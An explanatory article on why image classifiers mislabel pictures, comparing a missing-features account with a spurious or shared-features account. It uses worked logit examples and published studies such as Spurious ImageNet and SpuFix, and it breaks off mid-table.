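# Why image classifiers mislabel images: failing to resemble the right class or resembling a wrong one

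## How a classifier picks a label and two ways it can go wrong

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns one name from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "teapot". Almost all of them today are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training rather than by hand. They work well. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen models on 31,250 photographs, and the best agreed with the official label 90% of the time.

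Some of the remaining disagreements are errors in the official labels, but many are real mistakes by the classifier, and these can have different causes. When a classifier calls a teapot a vase, the picture may have scored too low as a teapot, or something in it may have raised the score for vase. The classifier's output can look identical in both cases.

### From pixels to a label

Training a classifier requires many pictures that people have already labelled correctly. Researchers in this field often use two collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a version of ImageNet with 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes. Each photograph has a single label, which paid online workers confirmed by vote. CIFAR-10 is much smaller, with 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes that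 include frog, ship and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*).

A picture enters the network as a grid of pixel values, which layers of arithmetic turn into other numbers. The numbers in the last layer before the scoring step matter most for this subject and are called the network's features. Features are properties of the image that the network measures and uses to score classes, whether or not a person would notice them. ResNet-50, a widely used design, has 2,048 of them. Some respond to things with an ordinary name, like a beak or a wheel, but nobody picks the features, and any given one may have no name.

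The scoring step is simple. For each class the network multiplies every feature by a weight belonging to that class, adds up the results, and adds one more number, the bias. The total is the class's logit, its raw score. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, write it in essentially this form:

zₖ = wₖ₁f₁ + wₖ₂f₂ + … + wₖₙfₙ + bₖ

Here zₖ is the logit, or score, of class k, f₁ to fₙ are the features of the picture, the w's are the weights on those features for class k, and bₖ is the bias. Increasing a feature raises the class's score if its weight is positive, lowers it if the weight is negative, and has little effect if the weight is near zero. The bias is the score the class would get if all the features were zero, and it is the same for every picture.

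The class with the highest logit supplies the label. Most classifiers also report probabilities, which they get by putting the logits through a formula called softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₘ))

where m is the number of classes. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them sum to one. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, works through a picture with logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. Softmax turns these into 21%, 69% and 10%. The order never changes, so anyone who wants only the label can skip the formula.

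Training uses the same probabilities. For each labelled picture, the procedure computes a penalty that grows as the probability of the right class shrinks (cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of that probability), then adjusts the weights to reduce it. If the picture in the textbook's example is a chicken, the adjustment pushes the chicken logit up in proportion to 0.31, the amount by which its probability fell short of 1. It pushes the cat and dog logits down in proportion to 0.21 and 0.10, the probabilities the network wrongly gave those classes.

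The network's weights for "vase" come partly from vases and partly from every teapot or jug that scored too high as a vase during training. A spout can therefore count against "vase" as well as for "teapot".

Dive into Deep Learning defines the margin as the logit of the true class minus the highest logit among the other classes. The classifier labels the image correctly when the margin is positive and incorrectly when it is negative. The size of the margin shows how far the two logits are from a tie.

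### One teapot, two mistakes

Suppose a classifier with only two classes, teapot and vase, receives a clear photo of a teapot and outputs a logit of 5 for teapot and 2 for vase. The margin is 3, and softmax gives teapot a probability of about 95%.

Now someone alters the photo in one of two ways. In one version, a cloth covers the spout and handle. In the other, the whole teapot is visible, but it is painted with a kind of pattern that appeared mostly on vases in the training pictures.

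| Photo | Teapot logit | Vase logit | Margin | Probability of "vase" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear teapot | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5% |
| Spout and handle covered | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 62% |
| Vase-like pattern painted on | 5 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 62% |

The classifier labels both altered photos a vase, with the same margin and the same 62% probability. With two classes, equal margins always give equal probabilities, because softmax depends only on the difference between the two logits. An engineer who saw only the label and the probability could not tell which photo had the cloth and which had the paint.

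Suppose the network has one feature for spouts and handles, with a weight of 3.5 for teapot and 0 for vase, and another for the painted pattern, with a weight of 0 for teapot and 3.5 for vase. Everything else, including biases, adds 1.5 to teapot's score and 2 to vase's. In the clear photo, the spout-and-handle feature is at 1 and the pattern feature is at 0, so teapot wins by 5 to 2. The cloth lowers the spout-and-handle feature to 0, which reduces teapot's score to 1.5, and vase wins with its score still at 2. The paint leaves the spout-and-handle feature at 1 but raises the pattern feature to 1, so teapot stays at 5 and vase wins with 5.5.

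Each photo illustrates one of the two accounts of misclassification. According to the missing-features account, a classifier mislabels an image because the image lacks features that the classifier relies on to recognise the true class, as the covered teapot does. According to the shared-features account, a classifier mislabels an image because the image has features that the classifier counts as evidence for another class, as the painted teapot does. Few researchers defend either account as a complete theory. They are better treated as two kinds of explanation, each of which might fit some mistakes and not others.

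Both failures can also contribute to the same mistake. If the cloth covers only half of the spout and handle, teapot loses 1.75 points, and if the paint is faint, vase gains only 1.75. Together, these changes give teapot 3.25 and vase 3.75, so the margin is again −0.5. Either change alone would have left teapot ahead by 1.25. Because the error required both, neither can be singled out as the "real" cause. We can only say how far each moved the margin, which here was by the same amount.

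Even that much depends on having the clear photo for comparison, and real mistakes usually come without one. For a photo of a teapot in somebody's kitchen, calling a feature missing means comparing the photo with some other teapot, or with an average of many teapots. Different choices could well give different answers.

Different logits can also give the same probabilities. Adding 3.5 to both scores of the covered teapot gives 5 and 5.5, exactly the scores of the painted one, and softmax probabilities don't change when the same number is added to both scores. Subtracting the vase's weights and bias from those of both classes gives a rewritten classifier with the same labels and probabilities for every picture. Its vase logit is always 0, and its teapot logit is the original teapot logit minus the original vase logit. In this classifier, the paint lowers the teapot score instead of raising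 the vase score. Dive into Deep Learning makes the same point in an exercise, where a two-class softmax has one redundant logit.

So with two classes, whether the teapot score fell or the vase score rose depends partly on how the final weights are written. Rewriting those weights does not change the features. The cloth still lowers a feature that favours teapot from 1 to 0, and the paint still raises a feature that favours vase from 0 to 1. This is a good reason to state both accounts in terms of features rather than scores. A third class also helps, because its logit gives the other two a common point of comparison.

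### A choice the classifier cannot decline

The classifier labeled the covered teapot "vase" even though its vase score was 2 points, the same as for the clear photo. The classifier has to pick some class, and vase now had the highest score.

Any ordinary classifier picks the class with the highest logit, so it always returns a class, and its list has no entry for "none of these". *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale, 2015) traced a family of odd errors to this forced choice and proposed OpenMax, an extra layer that estimates the probability that a picture belongs to no known class. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, lecture notes by Valdenegro-Toro (2026), describes the underlying condition as a closed-set assumption, meaning that a model trained on cats and dogs works as though nothing else existed.

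The reported probability does not fix this, because softmax only compares each class's score with the others. Suppose the teapot-and-vase classifier scores a photo of a bicycle −6 for teapot and −2 for vase. It outputs "vase" with a probability of 98%, the same as for a photo with scores of 2 and 6. Oursland (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models*, notes more generally that softmax has no "none of the above" option, so even a very odd input is assigned to some class, possibly with high confidence.

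Strange inputs do not usually produce high confidence, however. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied out-of-distribution inputs (those unlike a network's training data) across eight datasets. As the inputs grew stranger, the outputs tended to move towards a constant, close to the best guess the network could have made without seeing the input. In the networks they analysed, the features of strange images carried less and less weight in the later layers, and the biases increasingly determined the output. CIFAR-10 has the same number of training images in each of its ten classes, so the best guess without seeing the image is a 10% probability for each class. When the classes nearly tie like this, the chosen label is poor evidence that the image resembles any of them. Kang and colleagues did find exceptions, including adversarial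 images, which have small changes computed to alter the label.

Classifiers face pictures for which no label is right more often than the design of the test would suggest. When annotators working with Kisel and colleagues re-examined the 31,250 ImageNet photographs, they found 1,345, or 4.3%, that showed nothing from any of the thousand classes. The margin is undefined for those photographs because there is no true class whose logit could go into it, and the missing-features account can't be used to determine which features they should have had. The class list can also lack a name for one object in a picture while covering the rest. Another of the 31,250 photographs shows a seagull, which is not an ImageNet class. Its official label is "breakwater", and the annotators, working from the same list, chose "albatross" and "mountain".

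Wrong labels are not necessarily arbitrary. A seagull does look like an albatross, and a list of a thousand names will often include one that fits tolerably well. But because the classifier must pick a label even when none fits, the label alone cannot show that the image resembles that class. Anyone who claims a resemblance has to find it in the features.

Multimodal language models, newer systems that take in pictures and answer in free text, can sometimes avoid the forced choice by giving a name that is not on the list. GPT-4o, for example, called the seagull a seagull. Kisel and colleagues gave several such models all thousand class names and told them to pick one. GPT-4o gave an unlisted name for 5.3% of all the photographs, but for 16.4% of those that had no correct class. For LLaVA-OneVision, an openly available model, the figures were 26.8% and 42.5%. Both models gave unlisted names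 more often when no listed name fitted, but even then they usually picked a listed one. In one version of the test, the researchers replaced each unlisted answer with the nearest name on the list, which restored the forced choice.

In both accounts, "resemblance" means similarity as measured by the classifier's features, which may differ greatly from what a person sees. Bendale started from a set of images that networks assigned to a particular class with high confidence, though no human would. Neuhaus and colleagues found photographs of bird feeders, containing no birds, that several ImageNet classifiers labelled "hummingbird". The feeder is a spurious feature, meaning one that often accompanies the class in training pictures without being part of it. A feeder looks nothing like a hummingbird to a person, but it was similar enough by the classifiers' learned features for "hummingbird" to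 score highest.

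## The case that the image fails to resemble its own class

According to the missing-features account, many real mistakes happen the way the covered teapot's did: the evidence for the true class disappears, and another class then has the highest score even though its own score hasn't risen.

The best evidence that classifiers mislabel images because the images fail to resemble their own class comes mostly from research on related problems, such as how networks respond to very odd inputs or how to detect objects that belong to none of the known classes. The results are fairly consistent with one another.

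### How evidence fades on its way through a network

Kang and colleagues made the most detailed measurements. To show that a network's outputs drift towards a constant guess, they needed one number for how unusual a set of images is and another for how far the outputs are from the guess the network would make without seeing an image.

To measure strangeness, they passed the training images and the new images through a ready-made network, then trained a simple second classifier on the resulting features to tell the two sets apart. The out-of-distribution score is the average probability this second classifier gives that the new images are new. A score of 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell the sets apart, and a score of 1 means it always can.

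For distance they used the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

D = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ)

Here pₖ is the probability the network assigns to class k, qₖ is the share of training images in class k, and the sum runs over all classes. With ten equally common classes, D is 0 when the network assigns 10% to each class, and about 2.30 when it assigns all the probability to one class. Kang and colleagues averaged D over every image in a set.

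They compared the out-of-distribution score with how close the network's outputs came to the blind guess on eight datasets. On five, the network named what an image showed. On two, it estimated a number from an image, such as a person's age, and the last consisted of Amazon reviews. The strange inputs included corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, sketches of ImageNet classes, and clip art of furniture for a network trained only on product photos. The outputs moved closer to the blind guess as the out-of-distribution score rose.

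To find out why, the researchers examined two networks, a small one that reads handwritten digits and a larger one for CIFAR-10. They rotated the digits and added noise to the CIFAR-10 pictures in increasing amounts. Each layer multiplies the features it receives by a grid of weights, and the researchers measured the size of the result relative to its size for ordinary images. In the later layers, it shrank as the distortion increased, and the shrinkage grew from one layer to the next.

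This seems to happen because a trained layer responds strongly to only the few combinations of features that training images tend to produce. Kang and colleagues measured how much of an image's feature pattern lay along those combinations, and found that the share fell as images became less like the training images. The layer multiplies the rest of the pattern by numbers near zero, so the next layer receives a weaker signal, which it weakens further in the same way.

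The biases are the remaining candidate. When the researchers set the features in a late layer to zero and let the remaining layers run on biases alone, the output closely matched the blind guess. They found the same trends in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches and artistic renditions. They also proved, for a simplified kind of deep network, that features must stay within a very narrow range of patterns at every layer to have much effect on the output.

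One of their experiments tested what a network does when it isn't forced to choose a class. They trained a CIFAR-10 network to predict the reward for each action: 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. With no information about the image, a network would earn −3.5 on average by naming a class, so it would do better to abstain. As the researchers added noise, the network abstained more often. An ordinary classifier may lose evidence in the same way, but it must still name a class.

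The fading is a tendency, and Kang and colleagues reported two exceptions. Adversarial digits produced larger features than ordinary digits at every layer, and outputs further from the blind guess. In the network that estimates ages from faces, blurring the faces shrank the features as expected, but adding speckled noise enlarged them and raised the age estimates. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven skin texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noise added evidence for old age, which is the kind of mistake the shared-features account describes.

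A theoretical result seems to point the other way. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Hein and colleagues that a common type of network can become arbitrarily confident far from its training data. I think the two findings are compatible, because "far" means something different in each.

The proof concerns inputs that keep moving in one direction without limit, but a pixel cannot get brighter than white. A real picture can be very unusual without being far away in that sense.

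### Familiar features that never show up

Kang and colleagues measured the overall size of a network's features, whereas Dietterich and Guyer looked at which features are missing in novelty detection, where a system has to flag objects from categories it never trained on. A simple method that calls an object new when its highest logit is low works surprisingly well. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (2022), Dietterich and Guyer proposed that the method works because familiar features are absent, and that the network barely detects unfamiliar ones.

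In one experiment, a network was trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested on all ten. Images from the six known classes strongly activated about 10 features on average, while images from the other four strongly activated only about 6.

A lower count could just reflect different backgrounds, so the researchers ran a second experiment on photographs in which the outline of each object was already marked. They blurred only the object and recorded which features changed. This let them sort features by whether each responds to the object's presence or absence, and whether it counts for or against a given class. For an image of a novel object, they could then work out where its top class had lost points compared with an average image of that class. The figures below are for the most novel-looking image in their test set.

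| Feature responds to | Weight for the class | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Object's presence | Positive | 6.232 |
| Object's absence | Negative | 1.114 |
| Object's absence | Positive | 0.050 |
| Object's presence | Negative | 0.130 |

About 83% of the loss comes from features that normally support the class but were weak or inactive for this image. Almost none comes from the image activating features that count against the class (bottom row). This image was an extreme case, but across all 857 novel images, features that normally support the class accounted for nearly all the variation in the top score.

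The sorting depends on the signs of the weights, but the teapot example showed that we can change those weights without changing any label. Dietterich and Guyer address this by noting that each feature's weights in their network add up to almost zero across the classes, so a positive weight for a class means that the feature helps that class more than it helps the average class.

The evidence so far concerns objects with no correct label on the list. If the same explanation applies to ordinary mistakes, hiding enough of a known object should make it look as unfamiliar as a novel one. Dietterich and Guyer tested this with their blurred photographs. An image of a known object had a higher top score than an image of a novel one 67% of the time when the known objects were intact, but only 54% when they were blurred (chance is 50%). They did not report which labels the blurred objects received,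 so the experiment shows a loss of evidence but not what replaces it.

In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation, the attenuation hypothesis, for why networks fail to detect novelty. A class's weights are close to zero for many features, because those features matter only to other classes. An unknown object may activate such features in a very unusual pattern, but the near-zero weights remove most of that information before it reaches the logit.

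The COSTARR paper compares 40 images from one ImageNet class with the 40 unknown images that scored highest for that class. The average logits were 8.96 and 8.14, too close to separate the groups reliably, even though the raw features looked quite different. COSTARR, the paper's detection method, compares an image's features with the class average, both before and after weighting, then multiplies the result by a rescaled logit. The paper also tests how much each part of the method matters by removing the parts in turn. The scores below (higher is better) combine accuracy on known classes with success at rejecting unknown images, which in this test were photographs chosen to contain no ImageNet classes.

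| Information used | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXtV2-H | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted features only | 0.365 | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Raw features only | 0.681 | 0.773 | 0.809 |
| Both | 0.690 | 0.775 | 0.809 |
| Both, plus the logit | 0.699 | 0.782 | 0.812 |

The full method scores best in every column, but the versions differ widely only on ResNet-50, the oldest of the three designs, and even there the raw features account for most of the improvement. On two other sets of unknown images, the version without the logit did slightly better for one of the networks. The ablations support using the discarded information, but they are weaker evidence that a detector needs both kinds of information.

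On mislabelling, the two rival hypotheses agree that a class's score depends mainly on whether the features it relies on are active, and that unfamiliar extra features do little to lower it. However, Rabinowitz and colleagues add that when an unknown image has very large features, even small weights can produce a high score.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also dispute that unknown images have reliably smaller features. Some earlier studies found them smaller and others larger, and they see no consistent pattern. This limits how far Kang and colleagues' result generalizes. Features may well shrink layer by layer when the image is a heavily distorted picture of a known object, but this may not happen with a sharp, clean photo of something new.

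### Ordinary photographs with something missing

Most mislabelled images are neither distorted nor novel. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) distinguishes out-of-distribution images, which fall outside the range of the training data, from atypical ones, which are rare but fall within it. Atypical images, also called non-prototypical, are unusual examples of their class. To cover everyday errors, the missing-features account must also explain why these images are mislabelled.

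*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2021) presents Barlow, a tool that searches for such cases. It takes the images of one class, measures their features, and looks for the feature whose level best separates the images a classifier gets right from those it gets wrong. The researchers illustrate the idea with plates, which often appear with food in photographs but which a classifier should still recognise when empty. They give no error rate for empty plates, though they did measure error rates for other examples.

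A standard ResNet-50 mislabelled 31% of ImageNet's purses. It mislabelled 42% of the purses with a low reading on a feature that responds to buckles, and these accounted for 64% of all purse errors. Those figures imply an error rate of about 21% for the remaining purses, so the rate roughly doubles when the buckle is missing. The error rate was 25 percentage points above the class average for monasteries without greenery and 15 points above for syringes without markings.

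Unlike a buckle on a purse, greenery is not part of a monastery, but its absence has a similar effect on the classifier. If the classifier has learned to rely on a spurious feature, it can mislabel a clear photo that lacks that feature. The network had trained on these photographs, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the errors.

Singla and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence has limits. Their analysis is correlational. Purses without buckles may differ from other purses in many ways, and nobody removed a buckle to see whether the label changed. The features also came from a second network, trained to resist adversarial changes, because its features are easier for people to interpret. The classifier under study may not measure "buckle" in the same way, or at all.

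For *ImageNet-X*, Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) had people compare each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set with three prototypical members of its class, the ones a ResNet-50 had labelled correctly with the highest probability. The annotator for each image chose from sixteen ways it could differ from them, such as pose, background, lighting or texture. The researchers then used a text-matching program to pick out the main difference for each image, and compared error rates across 2,200 models.

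The models had very similar weaknesses. Errors were most common with differences in texture, differences in subcategory (an unusual breed, say) and objects blocking the view. One vision transformer, a widely used type of network, mislabelled 16% of the images overall, and about twice that share when one of these three was the main difference. The errors linked to blocked views fit the missing-features account. Those linked to texture are harder to attribute to one account, because a sheared sheep lacks wool but may also have a surface that resembles another animal's.

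By the researchers' counts, texture, subcategory or a blocking object was the main difference in only 949 of the 50,000 images. Even at double the usual error rate, these images would account for only about 4% of the transformer's mistakes. Most of its errors are probably on images that differ mainly in pose, background, colour or pattern, because these are far more numerous, even though models did comparatively well on them. Idrissi and colleagues also found that ImageNet's official labels are less accurate for the kinds of image on which the models make more errors, so some of the apparent errors on those images may be correct answers.

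### Objects in strange poses

Other experiments have found pose to be a serious problem, and the results here are probably better because ImageNet's poses are fairly ordinary. Annotators marked a difference in pose or position for about 80% of the images, so the training data contains plenty of that variation, but it contains very few views as unusual as a fire engine from below.

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, rotated 3D models of 17 objects through a full circle and tested 38 networks on the images. Accuracy was 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points lower than for upright objects, with an average drop of 29.5. It was lowest when the object had turned 90 degrees out of the plane of the picture, which often hides its most recognisable side. Networks trained on very large collections of images were the most robust. Combining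 rotation with changes in size lowered accuracy further, to about the product of the accuracies under each change alone.

Some wrong labels look like clear cases of missing features. The best network called a hammerhead shark another kind of shark when the hammer-shaped head was out of view, and Abbas and Deny think a person would have done the same. The network also called a bicycle a unicycle in many poses. Other labels are more ambiguous. The network mistook a tank for a shield, a cannon for a harp or a guillotine, and a chair for a plow. A tank seen from an odd angle loses its usual outline but may gain one rather like a shield's. Turning an object removes some features and reveals others, so a drop in accuracy alone is not evidence for the missing-features account over the other.

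*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested people and neural networks on pictures of objects with no background. For each picture, they chose between the right name and a wrong one that another network, EfficientNet, had ranked highly. On rotated objects, people with unlimited time scored 98.9% and the best of the five pure-vision networks scored 70.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. All five networks had been almost perfect on upright objects. People who saw the picture for only 40 or 150 milliseconds also did much worse than those with unlimited time, but they made different mistakes from the networks.

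About half of the rotated pictures were in the test because EfficientNet had mislabelled them. The best network got 82% of the other half right, which implies that it got about 58% right among those EfficientNet had mislabelled. That is close to a coin toss, roughly what one would expect if there were little evidence for either name. But the network could also have been sure of the right name for some pictures and sure of the wrong name for others. We would need the network's scores to distinguish between these explanations.

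Newer models have closed some of the gap. In the same test, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a multimodal model from 2024, scored 97.7% on rotated objects, while the scores of the GPT-4 and Claude models of the time dropped sharply. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) covers more recent vision networks, including DINOv3 and SigLIP2, and reports that extreme viewpoints still hurt performance, substantially so for SigLIP2. DINOv3 was the best overall, but among the worst on coat racks and guitar stands. The task was to mark out the objects in a picture rather than name them, so the results show that viewpoint still matters but include no wrong labels to examine.

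### Which wrong label wins

Fading evidence explains why the right label loses support, but it explains much less about which wrong label replaces it. With balanced classes, a network that has drifted all the way to the blind guess gives every class the same probability. Kang and colleagues' distance measure can't identify the replacement either, because with balanced classes it depends only on how spread out the probabilities are. Swapping the probabilities of "frog" and "ship" would leave it unchanged.

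Fading evidence may not cause a mistake. Suppose a clear photo gives teapot 5 points, vase 2 and jug 1, and a distortion cuts every score to a tenth, leaving 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Teapot's probability falls from about 94% to 41%, but it still wins. The label changes only if something affects the classes' scores unequally.

A bias can make a classifier mislabel a faded image. If vase has a bias of 0.4 and the other classes have none, vase loses 5 to 2.4 on the clear photo but wins 0.6 to 0.5 on the faded one. Oddly, this means the same few classes should collect the faded pictures, whatever those pictures show. The biases in Kang and colleagues' networks came out close to the blind guess, so they probably favour any one class only slightly when the classes are balanced.

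The better reply is that evidence rarely fades evenly. The cloth did not reduce vase's 2 points. In a near tie, even a small leftover score is enough to decide the label, and it would vary from picture to picture, as real mistakes do. One could object that vase earned its 2 points from a feature the photo shares with vases, which supports the rival account. But that feature was also in the clear photo, where vase lost, so the label changed because the evidence for teapot weakened.

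Near ties produce low-confidence mistakes, though, and some mistakes are made with high confidence. In a ten-class problem where the other nine classes have equal scores, a class needs a score almost 6.8 points higher than each of theirs to reach 99% probability. The features that remain in a faded picture won't produce a lead that large.

Missing features can still produce a confident error when two classes share nearly all their features. Suppose a classifier gives a clear photo 10 points for "hammerhead", 8 for "great white shark" and far fewer for every other class. If hiding the head lowers the hammerhead score by 4, great white shark wins by 8 to 6, with a probability of about 88%, even though nothing in the picture has become more like a great white. The confidence comes from the ordinary shark features that raise both scores, and the missing head only affects which of the two sharks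 scores higher.

This explanation works for sharks but much less well for a tank and a shield. It also fails for confident labels on objects whose class is not on the classifier's list. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a "familiarity trap", in which novel categories that closely resemble known ones get a known label with high confidence. Dietterich and Guyer expected that small computed changes to an image could also easily raise a familiar class's score, and Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) confirmed this in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*.

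Dietterich and Guyer's own data contain the same pattern. Among their 857 novel images, those with low top scores lacked the features that normally support the chosen class, while those with the highest top scores had those features more strongly than an average member of the class. None of the objects had a true class on the list whose features could be missing, and the network labelled the high-scoring images confidently because of the features it found in them.

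## The case that the image resembles another class

Confident mistakes are easier to explain if the picture contains something that the classifier has learned to count towards the wrong class. In training, a network learns whatever separates the classes in its photographs, including things that merely tend to be near an object. In ImageNet's training photographs, hummingbird feeders appear only under the label "hummingbird", so the network learns to raise the hummingbird score when a picture contains a feeder. Training would reduce this effect if feeders also appeared in other classes and pushed the hummingbird score too high there. Without such pictures, a feeder raises the score even when there is no bird.

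The shared-features account says that an image is mislabelled because it contains features that raise the network's score for another class. These features needn't be spurious, since two breeds of dog share most of what makes either one recognisable. But spurious features give the cleanest evidence, because they are not part of the class. The account needs evidence that such features raise the score and that the increase decides the label. Neuhaus and colleagues have done the most to show both, in a 2022 paper revised in 2023.

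### Splitting a score into parts

Because a logit is a sum, anyone can in principle read off where a class got its points. In practice there are too many features to go through, and some of them serve several classes at once. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore regrouped them. For one class at a time, they took all its training photographs, multiplied every feature by the class's weight, and used principal component analysis to find the combinations of products that vary most from photo to photo. Each combination is a component, and the logit becomes

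zₖ = mₖ + a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ

Here mₖ is the average logit of class k over its own training photographs, and each a is how many points an image gains or loses on one component compared with that average. For hummingbirds, one component corresponds to the feeder, which is fully visible in 15% of the training photographs and partly visible in another 15%.

Suppose the average hummingbird photo scores 9 for the hummingbird class. A photo of a feeder alone might lose 4 points on the components that respond to the bird and gain 3 on the one that responds to the feeder, for a total of 8. If every other class scores below 8, the classifier labels the photo "hummingbird".

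Finding the components that matter took some human judgement. The researchers used a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes, because altering an image to raise one of this network's scores tends to produce recognisable objects, whereas an ordinary network would produce noise. They started from a plain grey image and computed the change, up to a fixed size, that raised one component the most. For the feeder component, the resulting image showed a feeder and no bird. For each class, they kept the ten components whose images received the highest probability for that class.

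A person then looked at each of these images beside the five training photographs in which the same component was strongest, with heatmaps showing the regions responsible. The component counted as spurious if all of them mainly showed something other than the class. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious components remained, in 233 of the 1,000 classes.

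### Photographs of the feature without the class

A computed image might affect only the network it came from, so Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs with the same effect. They sorted the nine million pictures in OpenImages, a public collection, by how much of a component each had. From the top 625 that the robust network assigned to the class, they kept those that did not show the class but that three ordinary classifiers also labeled as that class. That left 77 photographs for "hummingbird" and 179 for "freight car". Many of the 77 showed red flowers, so the researchers added photographs of feeders from Flickr.

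The paper distinguishes two ways a spurious feature causes problems. In one, called class extension, the classifier applies a label to things outside the class. It calls a feeder a hummingbird, graffiti a freight car and eucalyptus leaves a koala. Ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to catch this, because their photographs come from the same sources as the training set and seldom show the feature without the object.

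A shared feature occurs in two of the classifier's classes, but more often in one than the other. Water jets, for example, appear in training photographs of both fireboats and fountains. More of the photographs with jets are of fireboats, so a jet counts towards "fireboat", and the classifier gives that label to many fountains. This kind of error lowers accuracy on an ordinary test.

The same feature can make an image look less like the right class and more like a wrong one. Feeders have parts that imitate flowers, and flowers are common in photographs of bees. Two of the paper's feeder pictures show bees on the feeder, and all four classifiers labeled them "hummingbird", although "bee" is on the list.

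### How much classifiers depend on spurious features

To compare classifiers, the researchers built a test set called Spurious ImageNet. It covers 100 of the features, each from a different class, with 75 photographs per feature. They included a photograph only if two people agreed that it showed the feature and not the class, and at least two of the four classifiers had given it the class's label.

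For the hummingbird class, the test pairs a photo that shows only a feeder with an ImageNet test photo of a hummingbird, and compares the probability of "hummingbird" that the classifier gives each. The AUC (area under the curve) is the share of such pairs in which the hummingbird photo gets the higher probability. An AUC of 1 means that it always does, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The table gives the average AUC over all 100 classes, with and without SpuFix, a correction explained below. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes.

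| Classifier | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC | Mean AUC with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 | 0.925 |
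| BEiT-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 88.6% | 0.921 | 0.927 |

None of these classifiers reached a score of 1, which ought to be easy when one group of photographs doesn't contain the object at all. Some classes also scored far below the averages. The robust ResNet-50's AUC for flagpoles was 0.279, so in about 72% of pairs it gave a flag without a pole a higher "flagpole" score than it gave a test photo from the flagpole class.

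A high AUC can also mislead, because it measures how well the classifier's scores rank photographs with the object above those without it, not whether the labels are correct. The ConvNeXt-L pretrained on ImageNet-21k had an AUC of 0.93 for quills, yet it labeled more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting without a quill as "quill". For ice-hockey pucks, its AUC was 0.69, and it labeled all the photographs without a puck as "puck". Pucks are tiny or not visible in the training photographs, and Neuhaus and colleagues concluded that the network had learned only the players and the rink, not the puck.

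Training on ImageNet-21k helped, for a reason that fits the shared-features account well. ImageNet-21k has separate classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, so a network trained on it is penalized for treating a feeder as a hummingbird. Some of the benefit remained after the network returned to the usual thousand classes, which don't include "bird feeder". A ViT-B scored 0.931 with the ImageNet-21k classes and 0.917 after returning to the usual thousand, compared with 0.850 for the same design trained only on the thousand.

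These numbers don't measure how often classifiers make such mistakes. The photographs come from near the top of a ranking of nine million, and each was included partly because at least two classifiers had mislabelled it. That selection also biases the scores against the four classifiers used in it, but it can't fully explain the low scores, because another group's robust ResNet-50, which wasn't used to choose the photographs, scored 0.651. The photographs do establish that a spurious feature can be enough for a classifier to assign a label when the object is absent.

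### Subtracting the feature's points

If the feeder's points are what produce the label, taking them away should change it. SpuFix does this to the score and leaves the picture alone. It subtracts whatever a picture has gained on the spurious components of a class:

zₖ(fixed) = zₖ − Σ max(aₗ, 0)

where the sum runs over the spurious components l of class k. The feeder photo in the example would lose its 3 points and drop from 8 to 5. A picture with less of the feature than the class average has a negative a, which SpuFix leaves as it is. To correct a different classifier, the researchers looked for the combination of its own features that rises and falls with the original component across the class's training photographs.

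On the robust ResNet-50, SpuFix raised the AUC for flagpoles from 0.279 to 0.819 and for bookshops from 0.332 to 0.932, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. Some of the correct answers it lost had relied on something other than the object, such as "balance beam" for a photo whose crop leaves out the beam. AUC rose much less on the other classifiers in the table, by 0.003 to 0.025, possibly because a component found in one network captures the feature only partly in another.

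SpuFix and the test set depend on the same components, so the evaluation risks being circular. Neuhaus and colleagues checked this by collecting 30 more photographs without using any classifier or component. Ten showed bird feeders, ten the buildings and canals that go with gondolas, and ten US flags.

| Photographs, ten of each | Labelled as the class | After SpuFix |
|---|---|---|
| Feeders, no hummingbird | 6 | 3 |
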